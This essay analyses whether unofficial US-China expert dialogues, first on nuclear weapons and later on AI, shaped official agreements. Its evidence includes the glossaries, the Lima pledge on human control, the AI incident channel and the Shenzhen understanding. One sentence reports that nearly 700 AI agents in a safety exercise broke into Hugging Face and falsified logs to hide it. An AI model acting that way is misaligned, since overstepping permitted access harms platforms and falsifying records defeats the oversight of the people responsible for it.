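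### Fifteen years of nuclear dialogue

In the early 2000s American and Chinese officials hardly discussed nuclear weapons with each other, so the US government paid for experts to do it. The "China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue" began in Beijing in 2004, and a sister series in Hawaii followed a year later. *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020) counts 22 meetings up to 2019. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on them, or roughly $230,000 a meeting.

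The Center for Strategic and International Studies ran the first rounds for the American side. The Pacific Forum, a think tank in Honolulu, then took over with the Naval Postgraduate School. According to Santoro and Gromoll, who both took part, one of their two Chinese partners was affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the other with the Foreign Ministry. Serving officials attended in a private capacity, which made the series Track 1.5.

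The meetings grew as they became established. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general and a regular participant, recalls in a chapter of Roberts's volume that 29 people came to the first Beijing round and more than 80 to some later ones. By then the Chinese team included diplomats, weapons scientists and officers from the Second Artillery, the force that operated China's land-based missiles. (It is now called the Rocket Force.)

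The Second Artillery approached the talks cautiously. Li (2011) explains in *Promoting Effective China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dialogue* that the Second Artillery first sent foreign affairs officers to watch, then sent professors who taught strategy at its colleges, and eventually let them speak. Before each round they met experts from other Chinese institutions to compare positions, so the dialogue also led parts of the Chinese system to talk to each other.

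The American organisers routinely debriefed their government. Before the talks, they consulted the State and Defense departments about timing, subjects and the messages they wanted to get across. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler, 2014) reports that they afterwards briefed government staffs in Washington and the military commands responsible for the Pacific and for nuclear forces.

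### Agreeing on words

Santoro and Gromoll estimate that the participants took four or five years to reach a common understanding of basic concepts. The term "deterrence" caused the most trouble. Chinese nuclear scientists translated it as *weishe*, but according to Li, *weishe* meant coercion in the PLA. An American who talked about strengthening deterrence could therefore sound to a Chinese officer as if he planned to coerce China.

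The term "strategic stability" caused a different misunderstanding. Americans used it to mean a situation in which neither country has a reason to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis or to start an arms race. Chinese participants took it to include the whole balance of power between the two countries, and some suspected that Washington wanted stability to stop China's rise.

A separate Track 2 project tried to settle such questions in writing. In 2006 the arms control committee of the US National Academies and a group of Chinese scientists began a glossary. They exchanged drafts by email, met several times and had outside experts in both countries review the text. The resulting book, published in both capitals in 2008, contained about 1,000 terms in English and Chinese. The AI experts at Brookings and Tsinghua, by contrast, ended up with two separate glossaries.

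Three years later, however, Li noted that the Second Artillery had not fully accepted the scientists' glossary. The officers who would have to interpret an American warning in a crisis were still using different terms from the scientists who had negotiated the definitions. Li suggested that the Pentagon and the PLA write a glossary of their own.

The glossary had one official successor. Chinese participants told Americans several times that working on it, and on terms in the Track 1.5 rounds, had prepared China to chair a similar project among the five official nuclear powers. Wheeler recorded this in 2014, while the five governments were still working on their glossary, so the participants weren't claiming credit for a finished success. He doesn't name them or say whether any took part in Beijing's decision. Still, this is fairly good evidence that writing the first glossary helped to produce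 the second.

In *Navigating Multipolarity*, van der Horst and Niu count only two products from nearly two decades of talks among the five powers: the glossary and a 2022 joint statement on preventing nuclear war. Agreeing on some terms helped officials agree on more, but they did not go on to agree on limits to their weapons.

### What the governments did with the rest

Several participants moved into government. Brad Roberts, who attended most of the Track 1.5 meetings, ran nuclear and missile defence policy at the Pentagon from 2009 to 2013. Anne Harrington, who had worked on the 2008 glossary, took a senior post in the US nuclear security administration in 2010. Elbridge Colby, now the Pentagon's policy chief, co-chaired a group of younger American experts who went to Beijing for nuclear discussions in September 2012. Li Bin, who made a career in unofficial exchanges, also served on the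 Chinese delegation that negotiated the treaty banning nuclear tests in the 1990s.

Knowledge and contacts evidently reached government this way. Li believes that expert exchanges helped both countries during the test ban negotiations, though he doesn't trace any clause of the treaty to them. Roberts, who had the best opportunity to turn what he heard into policy, wrote in 2020 that "U.S. policy has not been adaptive to insights gained in these meetings."

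His main example is missile defence. American officials had long assured Beijing that their defences were too limited to stop a large Chinese attack. Chinese participants explained that this didn't reassure them because China had promised not to use nuclear weapons first, so it planned to retaliate with whatever survived an American strike. If only ten missiles survived, a defence that could stop ten would leave China unable to retaliate. The participants understood the point, but the American government kept giving the same assurance.

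Specific proposals did no better. In November 2010 Hu Side, a former head of China's nuclear weapons programme, made a suggestion about missile defence. The next year Linton Brooks, a former US ambassador, developed it into a plan for government engineers from both countries to spend several days analysing what the American system could do against Chinese missiles. Lewis Dunn, another American participant, regretted in his chapter for Roberts that briefings on the subject never led to a joint analysis. Wheeler found no good mechanism for turning even modest ideas into government action. He proposed a regular forum where American participants could compare notes and talk to the responsible officials.

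The dialogue's most valuable result may have been a warning. Some Chinese participants thought that destroying American satellites early in a conflict would calm it down, because American forces depend on satellites and would have to back off. The Americans replied that such an attack would be highly escalatory and might in some circumstances justify a nuclear response. Santoro and Gromoll write that the Chinese seemed incredulous, and that both sides then took the subject much more seriously. If somebody reported this exchange to China's military planners, it could have mattered more than any agreed text, though only the planners would know whether it changed anything.

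### Why no sustained official dialogue followed

The Americans mainly wanted the series to prepare for official talks, and it failed to do so. Presidents George W. Bush and Hu Jintao had agreed on a nuclear dialogue in 2006, and defence officials met once, at the Pentagon in April 2008. China then put off the next session because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Obama administration invited Beijing to resume the dialogue. After Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, California, in 2013, many Chinese participants in the series said they would recommend accepting, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda. Beijing replied that conditions were not yet "ripe" and did not explain what would make them so.

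Chinese participants gave several reasons for the refusal. China had far fewer weapons and relied on secrecy to protect them, so it expected official talks to bring pressure for more openness. It also didn't want nuclear weapons to dominate its relations with Washington, as they had dominated Moscow's.

The experts mostly favoured accepting the American invitation. According to Roberts, their advice to accept seemed unanimous, but the Party leadership rejected it. One of the experts told Santoro and Gromoll's American colleagues that Beijing "was not listening to us". The advice apparently reached the leaders, so better debriefs would not have helped.

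The series then declined. The Chinese side did not hold the Beijing round in 2018, and no Rocket Force officers came to Hawaii in 2019. The American sponsor gave the Chinese organisers until March 2020 to reschedule the Beijing meeting, and ended its support when they didn't. According to Yao, the Americans gave four reasons: the Chinese organiser was unresponsive, China's growing and secretive arsenal required official talks, the dialogue had failed to produce any, and the Chinese delegates had become less senior.

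Her own explanation begins with the Trump administration, which sanctioned a PLA department and its head. Chinese participants also had trouble getting visas, and some complained of harassment at American airports. Roberts agrees that the wider relationship had soured, but he dates the loss of momentum to around 2009, when the participants had compiled a long list of each country's misperceptions and found that neither leadership seemed interested in correcting them.

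For years, Chinese participants described a small, "lean and effective" nuclear force and said that China would not seek parity with the United States. Then, from 2021, analysts found more than 300 new missile silos in western China. The assurance about parity may still be true, since estimates cited by van der Horst and Niu give China about 500 warheads and the American stockpile some 3,700. But it did not indicate how fast China's force would grow.

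Experts resumed the nuclear talks in person in Shanghai in March 2024. Liu Chong of CICIR, who is also on the Tsinghua team in the AI dialogue with Brookings, described the meeting in a Chinese magazine that September. Thomas published a translation in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Liu had the impression that earlier points of consensus were weakening.

Liu gave the example of "mutual vulnerability", the idea that each country could retaliate with nuclear weapons no matter how hard the other struck first. At earlier meetings, senior Americans had accepted this as a fact but explained that no president could say so publicly. In Shanghai, Liu wrote, a well-known American scholar said that the United States could accept retaliation by a few Chinese warheads but not by dozens or hundreds. Liu saw this as a new definition. An American could answer that the definition was the same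 and China's arsenal had changed. Either way, the earlier assurance had never become official, so Beijing could not hold Washington to it.

### Restarting military talks, 2022–2023

The best-documented case of ideas moving from unofficial to official talks concerns communication between the two armed forces, and it began with officials. China cut off direct military talks in the summer of 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then on Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that the Americans used Track 2 dialogues to suggest what renewed talks could look like, including the topics and the level at which the two sides would meet. They then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi announced the resumption at Woodside in November 2023.

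This is better supported than anything from the nuclear dialogues, because an official who worked on the decision describes the steps. She does not say what the Chinese delegates replied or how closely the final terms matched those the Americans had suggested. As the incoming president of the National Committee, she also had an organiser's interest in reporting a success.

A Chinese account from January 2024, *How to Make Nuclear Dialogue Happen* (Zhang, 2024), confirms that all dialogue stopped after Pelosi's visit and that the presidents later agreed to restore military talks. Zhang Tuosheng, a researcher at the Grandview Institution who also advises the Tsinghua centre, describes a broader repair of relations. It started when Biden and Xi met in Bali in late 2022, broke down over a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, and resumed when Secretary of State Antony Blinken visited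 Beijing in June 2023. Zhang doesn't mention Track 2 as part of the process.

Both governments therefore had their own reasons to restore the talks, and they might have done so without unofficial help. Track 2 probably made it quicker and less awkward to find terms. The meetings gave the Americans a way to find out how Beijing would react before they made an offer that China could publicly refuse. Because the idea came from officials, the case is good evidence that governments find these meetings useful, but not that experts bring governments new ideas.

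Nuclear talks briefly benefited from the same thaw. In November 2023 China's Foreign Ministry held consultations on arms control with the US State and Defense departments. Zhang wanted experts to revive their own dialogue and work out the format of a fuller official one. He proposed that both foreign and defence ministries take part and that the agenda include the use of AI in weapons. But in July 2024 China suspended the official talks over arms sales to Taiwan, the same reason it had given in 2008.

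### The seismologists of 1986

In May 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences that seismologists from each country would set up instruments near the other country's main nuclear test site. That summer American scientists started recording in Kazakhstan.

The United States and the Soviet Union were then arguing about a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had suspended Soviet testing and wanted Ronald Reagan to do the same. Reagan's administration continued to test, and one of its objections to a ban was that nobody could reliably detect cheating.

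The scientists could address that objection without relying on anyone's word. Their instruments measured how well the local rock carried vibrations and how much background noise there was. Such measurements help to show how small an explosion a station could detect. Their presence also showed that Moscow would allow foreigners with instruments near one of its most secret sites. In 1988 the two governments measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in a joint experiment.

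The sequence suggests that the private project made the official one easier, but other factors also contributed. Gorbachev was accepting inspections more generally, including in the 1987 treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles. The US government also preferred its own method, which measured the shock wave through a cable buried near the bomb. The scientists' clearest contribution was to show that monitoring on Soviet soil was feasible.

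American and Chinese AI experts share some of these advantages. Respected scientists on both sides know each other, and comparing tests of AI models is a technical task they can do without settling their governments' disputes. The delegates to the digital economy dialogue proposed something similar when they asked for testing methods that each country could interpret.

Access is much harder. A seismologist can learn about an explosion from a distance, but someone testing an AI model usually has to run it, and a company decides who may do that. The two sides could practise on models that anyone can download, though they would learn little about the powerful systems that companies keep to themselves. China's travel limits on AI staff and the fear of espionage are also obstacles. Fear of espionage ended an exchange programme between American and Chinese nuclear laboratories in the late 1990s,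 after a congressional committee accused China of stealing weapons secrets.

Gorbachev also had a political reason to let the Americans in, because he wanted outsiders to believe a test ban could work. A government is more likely to open its AI laboratories to foreign scientists if it needs them to confirm a claim it is making.

### When transfer works

Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, thinks it is almost certainly impossible to know whether the nuclear series moved the two countries a little closer to official talks or produced nothing beyond discussion. That may be true of the series as a whole, but individual cases allow firmer conclusions.

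Unofficial ideas reached governments when someone in power already wanted a result. Washington wanted its military contacts back, Beijing was willing to chair work on a glossary, and Gorbachev wanted a test ban. The Chinese experts who favoured nuclear talks had no such backing, and their seniority and agreement with each other made little difference.

Having an official body ready to take over also helped. The five nuclear powers had a working group for the glossary, and American officials had formal channels for negotiating the terms they had suggested. Hu and Brooks's plan for a joint study of missile defence had no comparable body or channel to take it up, because the two governments held no regular nuclear talks.

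Progress also depended on the subject. Beijing refused to discuss its own arsenal officially, but it worked with Washington to keep nuclear material away from terrorists, and the two governments opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016. Track 1.5 participants dropped this topic from their regular agenda because officials were already active on it. Governments find it easier to cooperate against a third party than to limit their own forces, so talks on the use of AI by criminals and terrorists may achieve more than talks on autonomous weapons.

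The AI experts of 2026 have one advantage over the nuclear experts, which is that an official AI dialogue now exists to receive their proposals. They can also work on the narrow questions of definition that the incident channel leaves open. But trade officials lead the dialogue, and many of the experts built their contacts in defence and foreign ministries.

### Do unofficial talks let governments avoid official ones?

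American officials came to suspect that the series of unofficial nuclear talks was making it easier for Beijing to refuse official ones. In unofficial talks, a government can hear the other side's explanations, complain about its policies and appear cooperative without committing itself to anything. It then has less to gain from official talks, where it would have to answer questions.

After years of American requests for official talks, Chinese participants began to say that such talks were unnecessary because the two countries already had a successful Track 1.5 dialogue. The Americans objected strongly and warned that this reasoning could end the dialogue. According to Roberts, they later ended it partly to carry out that threat.

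Li had rejected the charge in 2011. He compared the Second Artillery's officers with China's nuclear weapons scientists. Both groups kept equally sensitive secrets and had faced foreign pressure to talk, but the scientists readily joined international dialogues while the officers held back. He concluded that the officers lacked experience and that Track 1.5 was giving it to them, which should have made official talks more likely.

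His comparison explains why officers were nervous about speaking to Americans, but not why the leadership refused. The officers gained several more years of experience after he wrote, and Beijing still declined, so inexperience can't have been the main obstacle by then.

What happened after the Track 1.5 series ended gives little support to the objection that it kept Beijing away from official talks. If it had, Beijing should have agreed to official talks soon after the series ended. The arms control consultations came more than three years later, after a summit had improved relations, and lasted less than a year. The pandemic and the crisis over Taiwan make this evidence imperfect, but it seems more likely that Chinese leaders refused for their own reasons and that the unofficial dialogue gave their experts a polite way to explain the refusal.

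The United States also had less to withhold than the objection assumes. In 2010 it offered China a detailed briefing on its new nuclear policy, but only in an official meeting. China declined, presumably because it could learn most of what it wanted elsewhere. The Americans depended more on the dialogue because China publishes little about its forces.

Beijing was not always the one to refuse talks. According to Zhang, China said in 2019 that it was willing to consider a bilateral dialogue on strategic security and arms control, but Washington did not respond positively. The Trump administration instead wanted China to join its negotiations with Russia, so both governments could say they had offered to talk.

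The objection is weaker for AI, because Washington and Beijing have already agreed to talk officially. Officials could still leave the hard definitions to experts for years and present the experts' meetings as progress. Santoro wants organisers of nuclear talks to guard against this by saying from the start that their goal is official talks, and by spending the meetings on solutions instead of grievances. The advice is sensible, but organisers should be careful about enforcing it by walking out. When the Americans ended the nuclear series, they lost regular contact with Chinese strategists shortly before the new silos appeared.

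## Whether unofficial talks prepared the official AI agreements

American and Chinese experts discussed human control of nuclear weapons, human control of military AI and warnings about AI incidents before their presidents took up any of these subjects together. Several participants say that their talks prepared the official ones. That could mean:

- supplying ideas, when officials adopt a proposal that came out of Track 2;
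- supplying words, when negotiators use definitions or phrases that the experts worked out;
- supplying people, when the negotiators or their advisers already know each other from Track 2;
- readying a particular meeting, when experts find out what each side wants from it and help to fit the two agendas together.

A dialogue can do one of these without the others. For example, two delegations may develop a shared idea over years of meetings while the officials who need it still don't know each other.

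Most claims of influence are about ideas, and such a claim has four premises:

1. The idea appeared in Track 2 first.
2. Officials knew of it.
3. It changed what they did.
4. Without it, the agreement would not have come, or not then.

Outsiders can check who published an idea first, and delegates sometimes say which officials they briefed. Only an official's account or an internal document can show that the idea changed a decision, and that conclusion always requires a judgment about what would have happened without the idea.

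Experts propose so much that an unofficial proposal preceding a similar official agreement is weak evidence that it led to the agreement. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, cites Concordia AI's count of 12 Track 2 dialogues on AI safety between China and the West. If each produced five proposals, there would be 60, and almost any short official agreement would resemble one of them. The digital economy dialogue of October 2025 made five main recommendations on AI. The two governments have publicly taken up one of these, official talks that compare testing methods, which was also among the most obvious.

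### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who takes part in Track 2 talks on military AI, makes the boldest claim. He told NPR, in an interview that KPBS carried, that the commitment Biden and Xi made in Lima was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue" among experts on that topic.

| Date | Unofficial talks | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue begins | |
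| December 2020 | Its chairs call for human oversight of weapons that use AI | |
| October 2022 | | The US Nuclear Posture Review promises to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| April 2024 | The American organisers report that both teams want humans to control that decision | |
| May 2024 | | A State Department official asks China and Russia to make the same promise |
| October 2024 | | Biden issues a memo on AI and national security |
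| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi endorse the principle in Lima |

The dates give Shanahan some support. Experts had been discussing AI and weapons for five years, and the American organisers published the nuclear principle seven months before the presidents endorsed it. Officials very probably knew of it, since Colin Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon until 2023 and the Chinese team included researchers from state institutions.

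But as far as the published record shows, the American government stated the principle first, in its 2022 review, 18 months before the organisers' text. The delegates may have discussed it privately before then, though none has published a record of it. The Biden administration's October 2024 memo later prohibited using AI to get around the existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes*.

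Washington therefore needed no persuading, and the question is why Beijing agreed to say the same thing publicly. GZERO Media reported that China had resisted making such a declaration until Lima. American officials had publicly asked for one in May, and Asia Financial reported that they had spent months trying to overcome Beijing's resistance to nuclear arms talks in general. Kimmel writes that the two governments started a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024, but he doesn't give the month. If the group met before Lima, officials had their own forum for working on the statement.

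Official pressure and the timing of the meeting could explain the Lima pledge without help from experts. Lima was Biden's last meeting with Xi as president, so both men had a reason to want something to announce, and Beijing gave up little by making this pledge. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each country had already decided, for its own reasons, to keep humans in control, and that the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. If they are right, Track 2 can't have changed either country's nuclear policy in those talks, and at most made the announcement easier.

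The unofficial talks may well have prepared the agreement reached in Lima. China's leaders had avoided nuclear talks partly because they expected pressure to reveal more about their arsenal. Chinese experts who had discussed the principle of human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons with Americans could tell those leaders that it required no inspections and no figures. The Americans could tell Washington that their counterparts accepted it. Such reports might have saved the diplomats some months, but no official in either country has described receiving one. Shanahan knows what the delegates said to each other. But he had left the government years before Lima, so he is a much less reliable source on what persuaded Xi, and the evidence does not support his phrase "only possible".

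### What went wrong in Geneva

The Geneva meeting in May 2024 is some evidence against the idea that Track 2 talks prepare governments for particular meetings. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had by then held nine rounds of talks over more than four years. But Ryan Hass, who runs the project at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast. He said the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve.

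In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) attributes the failure to the choice of delegates. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks from AI, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. MacCarthy and Schonander give largely the same account and name the heads of the American team as Tarun Chhabra of the White House, who later joined Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department.

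These accounts disagree about what the Americans came to discuss. MacCarthy and Schonander think the meeting was about military uses of AI, and Singer thinks it was about extreme risks. According to News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026), the Americans raised misuse, including by China. These subjects overlap, but if well-informed Americans still describe their own side's purpose in three ways, the Chinese delegates may also have been unclear about it.

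The contrast between technicians and diplomats is also oversimplified, because on paper the Chinese delegation had more technology agencies than the American one. Sheehan writes in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* that China's Foreign Ministry brought the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs commission. He believes the American team came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

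The trouble was probably that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation. That department manages relations with Washington, and export controls were one of the main grievances in those relations. The US Commerce Department, which administers the controls, was also at the talks. Sheehan thinks the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which now coordinates the ministry's work on AI, would have been a better choice.

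Chinese experts give a milder account. In the June 2026 volume by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao calls the Geneva meeting "a cautious but meaningful step" and says it made AI a standing item in official talks. The second claim is hard to accept because officials had described the meeting as the first of several, according to News Times, and no other followed for more than two years. Sun's colleague Xiao Qian has since called that gap remarkable.

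Hass wasn't in government in 2024, so his account is presumably second-hand. It is credible partly because it is awkward for him to say that the officials came unprepared when his own project had been running since 2019. American participants in Track 2 had ample opportunity to learn that their Chinese counterparts would raise export controls. Either they didn't warn the delegation or the warning made no difference. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams put the official talks on their agenda in Bali, but that meeting took place a month after Geneva.

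None of this refutes the claim, made to DefenseScoop by an anonymous former official, that Track 2 talks helped get AI onto the presidents' agenda in 2023, since experts may help bring about a meeting without having a say in who attends.

The US and Chinese governments prepared the session planned for 27 November 2026 themselves. According to UDN, their teams discussed the agenda, topics and participants several times, online and in person. Hass had recommended this kind of preparation in July, but most diplomats who remembered the Geneva talks would have recommended it too, so the governments may not have been following his advice.

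### Who thought of the incident channel

The incident channel seems at first to be better evidence of Track 2's influence. Xiao Qian and Cai Cuihong both called for communication about AI incidents in May 2026. On 3 September, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggested that the relevant agencies start by designating contact points for AI emergencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis system. The contact points would cover serious accidents, unexpected behaviour by advanced models, major cyber events, failures in critical infrastructure and newly found vulnerabilities.

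Seventeen days later, American and Chinese negotiators met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. The Ukrainian site LB.ua relayed his remarks from Deutsche Welle in *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення* (2026). Bessent had an interest in presenting the idea as American, and Beijing hasn't said publicly whose it was. But his account fits a Reuters report from before the May summit that Trump's team wanted such a channel. It also fits Xiao's complaint that Beijing had set out no clear public agenda, which left Americans to shape many of the proposed topics.

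Officials had little need of experts to suggest a hotline, because Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963 and the American and Chinese militaries have a telephone link. Think tanks had also worked on crisis communication for years. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has a project called CATALINK to build a communications system that would keep working in a crisis. *Before the first AI crisis*, by three of its staff (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), notes that American officials announced plans for the incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington.

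News about AI's hacking abilities could by itself have convinced a Treasury secretary worried about American banks that he wanted a phone line to Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turn towards official talks to 7 April, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. During a later safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide it, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

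The two governments would therefore probably have opened the channel without Track 2. Experts may still have helped on the Chinese side. Any American official who read Xiao's essays would have learned that a prominent Chinese institute would welcome the idea, and her superiors probably would not have let her publish it twice if Beijing firmly opposed it. However, nobody on Bessent's team has said they read the essays.

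The leading negotiators did not come from Track 2, and so far the wording of the official texts has not either. Bessent and He Lifeng knew each other from trade talks. Liao Min, a Chinese vice minister of finance, was reportedly involved in setting up the AI dialogue with Bessent before the May summit, according to Sheehan, although his ministry has little to do with AI policy. The most noticeable phrase in the American text, "super intelligence", came from Trump.

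The experts' vocabulary could still help officials define an incident. After consulting Track 2 participants, Yuyuan Tantian put the grading of AI risks first on its list for November. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had discussed levels of risk in Dubai a year before. But Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies had already published their own classification of AI risks in 2025, so Beijing's negotiators can draw on an official source. If a future agreement used one of the glossaries' more unusual distinctions, such as Li Qiang's inclusion of terrorist misuse under loss of control, that would be good evidence that officials had borrowed from the experts.

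### Sun's proposal and the Shenzhen understanding

In his June 2026 essay, Sun proposed extending the Lima principle beyond nuclear weapons to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential", and suggested that experts could begin by discussing the definition and scope in Track 2. Five months later, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions. A supporter of Track 2 could easily present this agreement as another success.

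Sun's principle would apply to certain weapons, presumably the most powerful ones, however they were used, while Bessent's version applies to decisions or operations, whatever the weapon. A long-range conventional missile might fall under Sun's proposal even if it were used for a single limited strike. Under Bessent's narrower wording, coverage would depend on whether that strike counted as a major operation. Sun also wanted experts to define the terms first, whereas by Bessent's account the presidents agreed to a broad rule without defining its terms.

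Bessent's rule also does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and the Chinese account has only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. Xiao describes a July speech at an AI conference in Shanghai in which Xi had said almost the same thing. That speech is a simpler explanation for his words in Shenzhen than an essay by a Tsinghua fellow.

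The American half also has an official precedent. Since 2012 the Pentagon has required that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The Brookings–Tsinghua chairs' 2020 call for "appropriate human oversight" closely resembles that policy. The experts may have taken the Pentagon's wording to Beijing, and Bessent may simply have repeated it six years later.

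Experts still have details to work out. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error might start, escalate or prolong a war. The Brookings–Tsinghua delegates have worked through such scenarios for years but have published few of them. The scenarios could help officials decide whether a human should approve a whole operation or each strike within it.

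### What think tanks want the official AI dialogue to do

The governments left most of the content of their AI dialogue open, and think tanks have been quick to make suggestions. The most developed plan for incidents is in Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, which the think tank IAPS published before the November session. The paper proposes a standing body that would agree on definitions of risks and incidents, share information routinely, set notification procedures, and review each incident afterwards.

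If an agent built on an American model got into a Chinese hospital's computers, the agreed definitions would determine whether this was an incident. The procedures would specify which American office had to call which Chinese one and how soon. Once the hospital was working again, engineers from both countries would review what had happened so that the next warning came faster. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups that included technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry.

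Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such arrangements that talks last when they are regular and narrow and benefit both sides. The maritime talks continue, and a working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026 to discuss unsafe encounters, as reported in The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

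The agreement did not prevent a Chinese fighter from colliding with an American surveillance plane three years later, in 2001, and Beijing suspended the talks in 2022. It is also an imperfect precedent for AI because ships and aircraft are easier to see than software. Two navies usually know that an encounter took place and whose vessels were involved, whereas an AI incident may begin without either government knowing whose system is involved.

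Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents to their own government. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The lower threshold might lead to notifications every week, while the higher one might delay them until after the damage was done.

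In July, MacCarthy and Schonander proposed starting with regular exchanges between government specialists on a short list of risks, without bargaining or obligations. They suggested that red lines could come later, if trust grew, and thought Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. That forecast was partly too cautious, since the two governments agreed to an incident channel two months later, though they still have no red lines.

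Singer also wants the talks to start with testing. Officials could compare how they organise "red teams", the testers who try to make a model misbehave. They shouldn't reveal the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He wants American officials to plan these exchanges with the leading AI companies, which know best what a harmless-looking detail might reveal.

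Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, is more demanding. In the passage that MacCarthy and Schonander quote, he wants agreements that would probably constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints" on American capabilities. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, thinks arms control is the wrong framework for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he suggested standards and guidelines instead at a Brookings event in October. At the same event, Chan proposed that the governments share limited information about selected incidents, some of it already public, before they negotiate what each must disclose.

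Lewis has the stronger argument for now. An agreement to limit AI development would need a way to check compliance, and the two governments haven't yet agreed on what an incident is. Comparing tests requires much less trust. But a purely voluntary exchange would help little in an emergency, when an official needs to know whom to call and what the other side has promised to tell her. The incident procedures therefore seem worth negotiating even if nothing else is.

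The American experts mostly agree on keeping chips out of the talks. Singer rejects any deal that trades easier export controls for Chinese safety commitments, and McGuire would keep the controls in place and off the agenda. Xiao doesn't ask for such a trade, but she asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington restricted Chinese access to chips again on 16 November, eleven days before the planned session. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, according to the Bloomberg report in Mint. Bessent's department is therefore responsible for both the safety talks and part of the policy that Chinese experts blame for undermining them.

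### Choosing Chinese counterparts

A narrow agenda can still fail if the wrong people attend, as they did in Geneva. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, matches each subject to a Chinese body.

| Subject | Counterpart | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests for advanced models | Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes and enforces most binding AI rules |
| AI policy as a whole | National Development and Reform Commission | Coordinates the ministries and has close ties to He Lifeng |
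| Where the science is heading | Ministry of Science and Technology | Advises the top leadership on science |
| Industrial uses and standards | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees industry standards bodies and testing |
| International governance | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Leads China's AI diplomacy |

China's internet regulator designed the country's system for testing AI models before release, and bodies under it have begun to write standards for extreme risks such as loss of control. It also reports to a Party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. But for years it tested models mainly for politically unwelcome content, and it has little experience of discussing technical rules with foreign officials. Sheehan would give it a working group but let the planning agency lead the delegation.

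He finds the same problem across the system, where the Chinese officials who deal easily with Americans often have little power, and those with power often have little experience of foreigners or interest in them. Track 2 experts could help by explaining one group to the other. Xiao sees a related gap in both countries, where companies and universities understand advanced AI best but only governments can act in a crisis.

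Sheehan admits that parts of his map are informed guesswork, and the Chinese side will choose its own delegates regardless. He expects the most important measures to be the ones each country takes at home. Talks can spread good testing practices, but he doubts that either government will restrain itself because the other promised to do the same.

### The case against talking

Some Americans think the official AI dialogue is a mistake. Kimmel, who favours talks himself, sets out their reasons. They argue that Beijing gives up little in negotiations and benefits when long discussions delay American action. Either government may want a meeting mainly to look responsible or to add to a list of summit results. The two governments also use words such as "secure" and "controllable" for different things, so they could reach an agreement while still disagreeing about what it means.

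The critics can point to past failures. In 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise depended on each side's intent, which neither trusted the other to judge, and it soon broke down. During the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his counterpart on the military telephone link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

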